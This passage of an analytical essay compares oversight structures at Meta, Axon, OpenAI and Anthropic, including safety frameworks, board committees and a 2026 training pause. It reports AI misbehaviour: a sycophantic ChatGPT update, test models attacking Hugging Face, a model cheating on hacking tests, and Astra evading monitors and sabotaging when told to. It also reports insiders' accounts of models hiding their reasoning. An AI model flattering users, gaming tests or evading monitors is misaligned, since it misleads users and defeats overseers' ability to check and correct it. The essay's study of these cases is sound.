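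The Board can make binding decisions about AI output only when somebody posts it. In February 2024 it let an edited video of President Biden stay up, but called Meta's policy on manipulated media incoherent, partly because the policy covered only videos made with AI. Two months later Meta announced broader labels for AI-generated content. The Board's binding powers don't cover private conversations with a Meta chatbot or decisions to release a model, because neither is a post. If Meta launched the medicine chatbot from the first section and a user shared a screenshot of a dangerous answer on Facebook, the Board could rule on the screenshot but could not order Meta to fix the chatbot. In its December 2025 report the Board said it planned to pay more attention to how companies deploy AI, which would widen its advice but not its binding powers.

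### The two boards on the five questions

| Question | Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses? | Axon chose the first members, and existing members ratified later ones. Axon replaced the board after the resignations. | Meta helped choose the first members. The Board now selects new ones, whom the trustees appoint. The trustees may remove members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their rulings. |
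| Who pays? | Axon, directly | A trust that Meta funds |
| What may they see? | Products in development | Disputed posts, and the information Meta gives in answer to questions |
| May they publish? | Yes, once Axon has made a product public | Yes, including rulings against Meta |
| Does their "no" hold? | No | Yes on single posts, no on policy |

The Oversight Board is better protected. Its dismissal rule resembles the one Schuett and colleagues proposed for ethics boards, and executives cannot stop a member's pay. However, Meta appointed the trustees.

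Axon's board had better access for preventing harm because its members could question engineers while a product was still easy to change, whereas Meta's Oversight Board usually reviews a post after it has spread. The Oversight Board also depends on Meta to answer its questions. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked Meta, then called Facebook, 46 questions. The company declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. The Board later said that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment.

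The decisions before the two boards also differed in how much they mattered to the companies. Meta can restore or delete one post without losing much money, which may be why it was willing to make those rulings binding. A binding vote by Axon's board would have stopped the chief executive's drone project, which Friedman described as "one of his dreams". No company in these cases gave outsiders a binding vote on a decision that important to it.

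### Is resignation an advisory board's only sanction?

An advisory board can punish a company that ignores it by criticizing it publicly as well as by resigning. Smith ignored the Axon board's vote and private pleas, and the project stopped only when members were about to leave. By then, the board had also criticized Axon in a unanimous public statement, and Smith credited the public discussion for his change of mind. The order of events fits the view that the threat of resignation mattered, but it doesn't show that the threat was decisive.

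The board's right to publish had also been effective earlier. The 2019 report asked Axon to respond in public, so city councils, civil-rights groups and customers would have seen a refusal. The board obtained the promise on face recognition without any resignations. The former members used the right again in January 2023 to publish the reasons for their vote in the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes alternatives to violence, also submitted a shareholder proposal that Axon stop developing Taser drones, and criticised the company for not seeking meaningful input from its board.

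These sanctions depend on someone outside the company, such as a customer, an investor or a legislator, reacting to what the board has published. If no one does, the company can ignore a critical report as easily as a private memo. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine, concluded that ethics needs law as a "backstop".

Resignation is probably the more powerful sanction, because it shows that people who have seen the company's plans no longer trust it. But a board can resign only once, and it loses its access when it does. Axon had a replacement board within about three months, led by an Axon executive. When face recognition returned in 2025, Friedman had to criticise the trial without the right to question Axon's engineers or see the test results he was asking for.

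## OpenAI: safety teams, a written framework and a training pause

A committee of OpenAI's board can stop the release of the company's most important models, a kind of power that neither Axon's ethics board nor Meta's Oversight Board had. Employees do the everyday safety work, and OpenAI has reorganised their teams about as often as Google has reorganised its own. They work under a written safety framework that leaves the final decision on a release to the chief executive. The framework's hardest test came in August 2026, when OpenAI found that a new model might have reached the highest danger level the framework defines.

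### Teams that came and went

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept this promise, because only OpenAI could see how it allocated its chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20%.

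| Team | Dates | Task | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023–May 2024 | Research on controlling highly intelligent AI | OpenAI dissolved it after both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advice on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work | OpenAI disbanded it when its leader, Miles Brundage, left |
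| Mission Alignment | September 2024–early 2026 | Promoting OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit everyone | OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams |
| Preparedness | From October 2023 | Testing models for catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | Disputed since August 2026 |

When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that neither it nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that Joshua Achiam, the head of Mission Alignment, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". Achiam had left the company by August 2026.

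The first three teams did research or gave advice, and reviewing launches was not their main job. Closing them removed people who had the time and the job title to raise long-term risks, though it did not remove a veto. Preparedness was closer to release decisions, so what happened to it matters more for launch review.

### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team changed leaders often. In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a new head of testing for severe risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, who moved about five months later to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself.

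In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

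The two sides disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists, but neither disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

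Brockman's argument resembles Google's case for moving its researchers into DeepMind in 2024. Warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. But if a biology specialist and a cybersecurity specialist work in different teams, each may see an acceptable risk and miss how the two combine. Jain could assess the combined risk if all the specialists report to her. How much that protects the public depends on whom she reports to and whether she can delay a launch.

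The Next Web argues that the old structure made a named team responsible for deciding when a model had become too dangerous. But under OpenAI's own rules, the team only tested models and wrote reports, while other people made the recommendation and the decision.

### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. The second version tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

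In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a single broad instruction.

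OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model rated High, and also during development if the model is rated Critical, even if it never plans to release it. The 2025 text did not define adequate safeguards for a Critical model, and it required staff to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified them.

A release goes through several steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
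2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, what would prevent it and how well those defences work.
4. The group recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides.
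6. The board's Safety and Security Committee may review the decision and reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group has no veto. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without it. According to the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it can't block a launch by delaying its recommendation. Leadership could also decline to reappoint a member who keeps objecting. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations internally. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a major deployment, but makes no such promise about the group's recommendation.

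The framework also covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The medicine chatbot's possible $2 billion in harm to outsiders would probably have fallen below that threshold.

### What changed between the two versions

OpenAI set up the Safety Advisory Group in the first version of the framework and assigned safety drills to the Preparedness team. In 2025, it prioritised continuous attempts to break its safeguards over drills. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, leaving political manipulation to its usage rules, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research.

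A less visible change makes it harder for outsiders to point to a broken rule. The framework's first version had four risk levels. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and could keep developing it only if it scored high or lower. The second version dropped the low and medium levels. OpenAI also stopped rerunning capability tests on models with their safeguards switched on, calling the approach flawed. The Safety Advisory Group now judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That may well be more realistic, since a model can pass a fixed test and still fail against a determined attacker, but outsiders can't check a judgment as easily as a score.

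The 2025 text also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that a safeguard does less good once the same danger is available elsewhere. The weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met, and it would profit from weaker requirements.

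As with releases, the group recommends changes to the framework and the leadership decides. Parts of the framework are explicit commitments, but the chief executive can change them, so they are independent only to the extent that the board's committee steps in.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The framework did not cover this kind of failure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

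OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, earning rewards for good answers. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new reward, combined with other changes that had each looked useful alone, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

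Before launch, staff ran automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery.

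OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of that work had produced a test that a model had to pass before release. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Tests for deception and false statements mainly tracked progress and did not directly block launches.

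So the people deciding had good scores and pleased users in favour of launching and unease among experts against it, and they chose to launch. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

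OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". Ethics workers described a similar problem to Ali and colleagues, in which concerns that aren't quantified lose out to products with good metrics. OpenAI had asked for expert judgement, but the experts could not delay the launch when they had doubts. OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision or how many testers had doubts. The number matters because a few vague remarks would have been easier to overrule than a shared warning.

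Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer to try early versions, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. It published results from flattery tests when it released GPT-5 that August. The promise to block launches is more important, but outsiders can't check it because they don't see the testers' comments on models that OpenAI goes on to release.

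### The slowdown of August 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Soon afterwards, tests of an unreleased model called Astra showed large advances in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

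| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week training pause and a hold on its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol |

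The pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives three reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident, early evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in the company's own research. The company used the time to isolate its research systems better, attack them in tests, and monitor more of its training. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while researchers tested smaller ones.

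OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

The framework may not have caused the pause. Fortune connects the two because OpenAI had committed to stopping development at the Critical level. But OpenAI later wrote that it had paused some training for two weeks "after" the Hugging Face incident, and it did not date the pause in either of its posts. If the pause began in July, the finding of 7 August cannot have triggered it, though it could have prolonged the wider slowdown.

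OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. Some training and testing continued under the strictest security rules, while a "significant number" of other tasks waited until their systems met the new standard. OpenAI could argue that this followed the framework, which required staff to halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards. However, OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it still described the update as future work, although it already had such a model.

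OpenAI reported that the slowdown brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. Staff also gained a limited power to stop work. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to continue, whereas the reviewers in the practitioner studies had to prove that a product should wait. The rule covers individual training runs and tests, not decisions to release a model.

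### Before the two Astra releases

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer. OpenAI also judged its safeguards good enough for release. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a simulated test with very hard hacking tasks, Sol tried to cheat 56% of the time and Astra never did.

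However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it could better control the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model would be reliable in every setting.

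In its post of 1 September, OpenAI wrote "we believe" about the safeguards but did not say who had accepted the remaining risk or what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended. The 2025 framework gives the decision to accept that risk to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates.

The same rule would apply to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two categories, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A High rating in self-improvement means the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assigned to each of them would. At that level, the framework requires stronger security but not a pause.

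Testing by SecureBio, an outside organisation that studies biological risks, led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation received access on 26 October. OpenAI gave it several variants, including one without the separate filters that normally screen biological requests. That variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been protected anyway, but the change added a second layer of protection in case the filters failed.

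SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio had found a specific fault while there was still time to fix it, and it published its account afterwards. It could not have delayed the launch if OpenAI had declined to fix the fault.

### The board committee and two attorneys general

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. OpenAI (2025) describes the committee's job as overseeing major model releases. In September 2024, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair and Altman left the committee. OpenAI's spokesperson declined to comment on Altman's departure from it, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

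The committee gained firmer legal support in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to oppose the change. They let it proceed on conditions, including these:

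- The committee belongs to the foundation, and can require safety measures up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend the board's meetings and see its information on safety.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
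- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

The terms about structure are the easiest to enforce. If OpenAI moved the committee under the company's board or removed the committee's power to halt a release, an attorney general could see the breach and take the company to court. The duty to consider only the mission is harder to enforce, because a director who cares about revenue can describe a launch as good for humanity. No term requires the committee to use its power to halt a release, so an attorney general would have little to enforce if it approved a dangerous model in good faith. Members of the public generally have no right to sue over how a charity's directors use their judgement.

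The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI's posts about the August slowdown and the September release don't mention the committee. The committee may have pressed for the delay in private or had nothing to add.

The committee's independence also has limits. When the agreements took effect, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the conditions required only two, including Kolter, to be off it within a year. The foundation then owned about 26% of the company. A stake of that size would be worth $260 billion at the $1 trillion valuation that CTech mentions for a possible share sale. The money would go to charity and not to the committee's members, so their conflict of interest is milder than an executive's, but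 they still oversee launches that could make their own foundation much richer.

Even so, the committee has more power than any reviewer described so far at Google, Microsoft, Axon or Meta. If it learns of a disagreement in time, it can reverse the chief executive's override, which nobody could do in the invented launch. The Safety Advisory Group's members would have to count on their recommendation reaching the directors intact. People familiar with Google's review of Bard said a manager had removed the recommendation made there.

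### Employees who think some models should never be released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published a week after the November release, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

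OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and cited a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security.

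The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a large share of the staff or a worried minority. They described models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. That claim has some public support, because OpenAI had reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. But OpenAI's result came mostly from tests in which staff told the model to try to evade monitoring, so it is weaker evidence that models do this unprompted.

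The two companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would make a review tied to public release much less useful, since a model could do harm without being launched. OpenAI's framework does cover some systems that only its staff use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and proposed that developers be required to document their safety evidence before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The company said it was writing a framework to make this a rule. The proposal would move the main decision from the launch to the training run, which outsiders such as SecureBio have so far had less chance to examine.

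## Anthropic: a scaling policy, a trust and a refused contract term

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in September 2023 to make its training runs depend on safety precautions. OpenAI published a framework with a similar rule about three months later. Anthropic withdrew the unconditional form of its promise in February 2026. Two days later it refused a contract term demanded by the US Defense Department, although the refusal put billions of dollars of revenue at risk.

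### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) is modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI safety level lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions that must be in place if a model reaches them. The policy covers only catastrophes, on about the same scale as the "severe harm" in OpenAI's framework.

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model further, Anthropic would need security good enough to make theft of the model by criminals or terrorists unlikely. It could release the model only if world-class experts attacked it and failed to get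 meaningful help with a catastrophe.

Staff had to test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better training methods. They aimed to set the warning line so that a model at the line would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model just under the line at one test would have at most four times as much by the next, so it should still be short of the danger point.

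If a model crossed the warning line before the precautions were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training could not resume until the company had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, staff would lock away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior managers would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. The company called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which it wrote for the British government.

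A Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, had to report to the board every quarter and list any failures to carry out the policy. The role later expanded to include approving training and release decisions. Both people known to have held it, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, are co-founders of Anthropic. A co-founder is harder to ignore than the junior testers in Ren and colleagues' study, but also has far more money at stake in a launch.

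The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders. Anthropic also allowed for "a substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, it would consult governments and publish as much of its reasoning as it could.

### Small revisions, then a rewrite

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its scaling policy. In October 2024 the company admitted several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It said that rushing had made the tests worse, which is plausible, and that the lapses had posed minimal risk.

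A revision in May 2025 deserves more suspicion. Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, instead of only those working for a hostile state, from the thieves that level 3 security had to stop. Eight days later, it released its first model with level 3 protections. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

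Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ended that commitment when it took effect on 24 February. Version 3.4 followed in July.

| Clause | September 2023 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When work must stop | Whenever the required precautions are not ready | In two situations that depend on competitors | The same two, and Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in others |
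| What rivals' behaviour changes | Nothing, outside an extreme emergency | Whether Anthropic must delay | The same |
| Required safeguards | Specific controls for each level | Anthropic's own plans, plus stricter advice for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone | The same |
| Who amends the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, in consultation with the trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the responsible officer | The same |

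In the first of the two situations, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

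Both conditions are hard to meet. A single careless competitor near the front removes the duty to delay in either case, and a pause would hurt Anthropic most in a race with several close and uneven rivals. The sentence about strongly considering a pause in other situations leaves the company free to stop, as it always was, but an outsider could never show that Anthropic had not strongly considered one.

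### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do research on the most advanced models or influence policy as a leading developer. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

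The argument has some merit, because a pause that hands the lead to a worse company could increase the total risk. But Anthropic had considered a version of it in 2023 and rejected it. A footnote to the first policy excluded rivals' models from the baseline for judging Anthropic's own, because other companies' dangerous models would not make Anthropic's acceptable. The stated aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom". The logic of competition was the same when Anthropic wrote the later document, but its rivals had got closer and keeping the promise meant giving up more.

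Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast" to upset some people, but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that Anthropic had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He is right that Anthropic could revise the policy, but the 2023 clause on loosening it was about a bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, a very different situation from ordinary commercial rivals having weaker policies.

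Another objection is that the policy has lost its fixed lines. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Time magazine in February that danger might now grow gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. Anthropic answers that specific lists of controls had proved too rigid, and that developers should instead have to argue that their systems are safe. The change makes it harder for outsiders to show that a company broke a rule, as did OpenAI's decision to drop its risk scores in 2025.

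The rewrite added requirements for Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and in some cases let an outside organisation read the full report and publish a critique. The chief executive and the responsible officer decide whether a report is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that competitors pose the same danger anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

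### Is a promise that its author may amend a commitment?

The 2023 promise was at least partly an explicit commitment, because outsiders could have shown it was broken if Anthropic had kept training after its own test results crossed a threshold. It was not independent, because the board could rewrite it. According to a comment by Kingston, a business ethics professor, directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board only with an appointment on 14 April 2026, seven weeks after the new version took effect. So although the trust had a right to be consulted about the change, its appointees did not have the votes to block it. Neither the policy nor the log records what the trust advised.

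A promise that a company can amend still constrains it somewhat. Anthropic published each version of its policy, usually with the changes marked, so anyone can see what it gave up and when. Because it had put a three-month limit in writing, it had to admit that tests were three days late. Managers who want to break a published rule have to change it publicly first, and some may decide against it to avoid the embarrassment.

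That is a weak restraint on the decisions that matter most. In the invented launch in the first section, waiting made financial sense only if the company faced a penalty of more than $37.5 million. A company that can amend its promise faces a few days of bad publicity instead. Anthropic doesn't have to give advance notice, since it may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A company is also most likely to amend a promise to pause just before it would apply, because nobody knows what the pause would cost until then.

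Anthropic also made a smaller change that is easier to miss. In February, it promised to share complete Risk Reports with its "regular-clearance staff". By July, it promised complete copies to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest. There may be good security reasons for this, but employees who can compare the private report with the public one are among the few people who could notice a misleading omission.

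### The trust that elects the directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI, but the public cannot dismiss directors who neglect its interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as the remedy. Its five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, has chaired the trust, and later appointees include the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve.

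The trust's main power comes from a special class of shares that earn nothing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, says these shares generally let the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The board had seven seats, so a majority was at least four. The trust has no general right to stop a model. To stop a release, it would have to persuade its directors or replace them, which is slower than halting the launch directly, as OpenAI's safety committee can.

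Revisions to the scaling policy have given the trustees a little more power. Since April 2026 they have been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Their closest power to a veto is approving reports that rely on competitors' behaviour. However, the chief executive and the responsible officer write the justification, so they have considerable influence over whether it relies on that behaviour. The board can also remove all these powers by amending the policy.

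For most of the trust's existence, it has been unclear who can overrule it. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details and said that stockholders could apparently override, change or abolish the trust. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a legal paper that argued Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's but also criticized the power of a supermajority of investors to end the trust.

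The October filing moved much of the power to the founders. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of five classes of share is for sale. A company owned by the seven co-founders would hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose, so new investors could not outvote the founders even if they all agreed. Other employees would get a separate class of shares with votes on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

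This protects Anthropic's mission from impatient shareholders better than it protects the public from Anthropic's managers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, are both founders. If Mowshowitz is right, they cannot remove the trust's restraint by themselves, which brings it close to an independent commitment. But the others who must consent are employees, many of whom own shares that would lose value in a long pause. The accounts from inside the two laboratories in the Axios report suggest that employees may also be the group most worried about safety, so their votes are hard to predict.

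There is no publicly known case in which the trust opposed management or made Anthropic do something its founders did not want. It may have changed decisions in private, and directors who agree with the chief executive have no reason to object publicly.

### The contract term that Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was over a different kind of limit, on how a customer could use its model. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was soon in use on classified networks. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions: mass surveillance of people inside the United States, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

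The department replied that it had no plans to do either, that the law already restricted both, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. This position has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not a software company, and commanders need to know that a tool will work when they use it. Dario Amodei argued that existing models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. He also thought surveillance law had fallen behind the technology, since AI can assemble a detailed picture of almost anyone from data the government can legally buy.

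Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. He threatened to end the contract, declare Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, or compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. On the 27th, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, a measure designed for foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.

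Anthropic stood to lose more from the designation than from the lost contract, because the designation threatened its sales to the many companies that also work for the military. Its executives told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by as much as several billion dollars. The refusal also appealed to some customers, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The dispute did not cripple the company, which according to Mowshowitz had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, but Amodei could not have known that in February.

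Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during a conflict. It agreed to hear the case quickly.

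As of April 2026, the two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Defense Department contracts, while other agencies could keep using Claude. Both rulings were provisional, and neither settled whether the designations were lawful.

No other company described so far kept a stated limit at such a visible loss to itself. Google signed its classified Pentagon contract that April without a veto. But no outsider required Anthropic to keep its limit. Amodei could have signed, and neither the trust nor the responsible officer is known to have had a formal say. The refusal is evidence about the people running the company in February 2026, and a successor could decide differently under the same rules.

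The form of the limit probably also made it easier to keep. The department needed Anthropic's signature, so the company could keep its word by not signing, and giving way would have been public. A promise to pause training requires managers to stop their own staff, month after month, while competitors continue and few outsiders can tell what is happening.

### The threshold of November 2026

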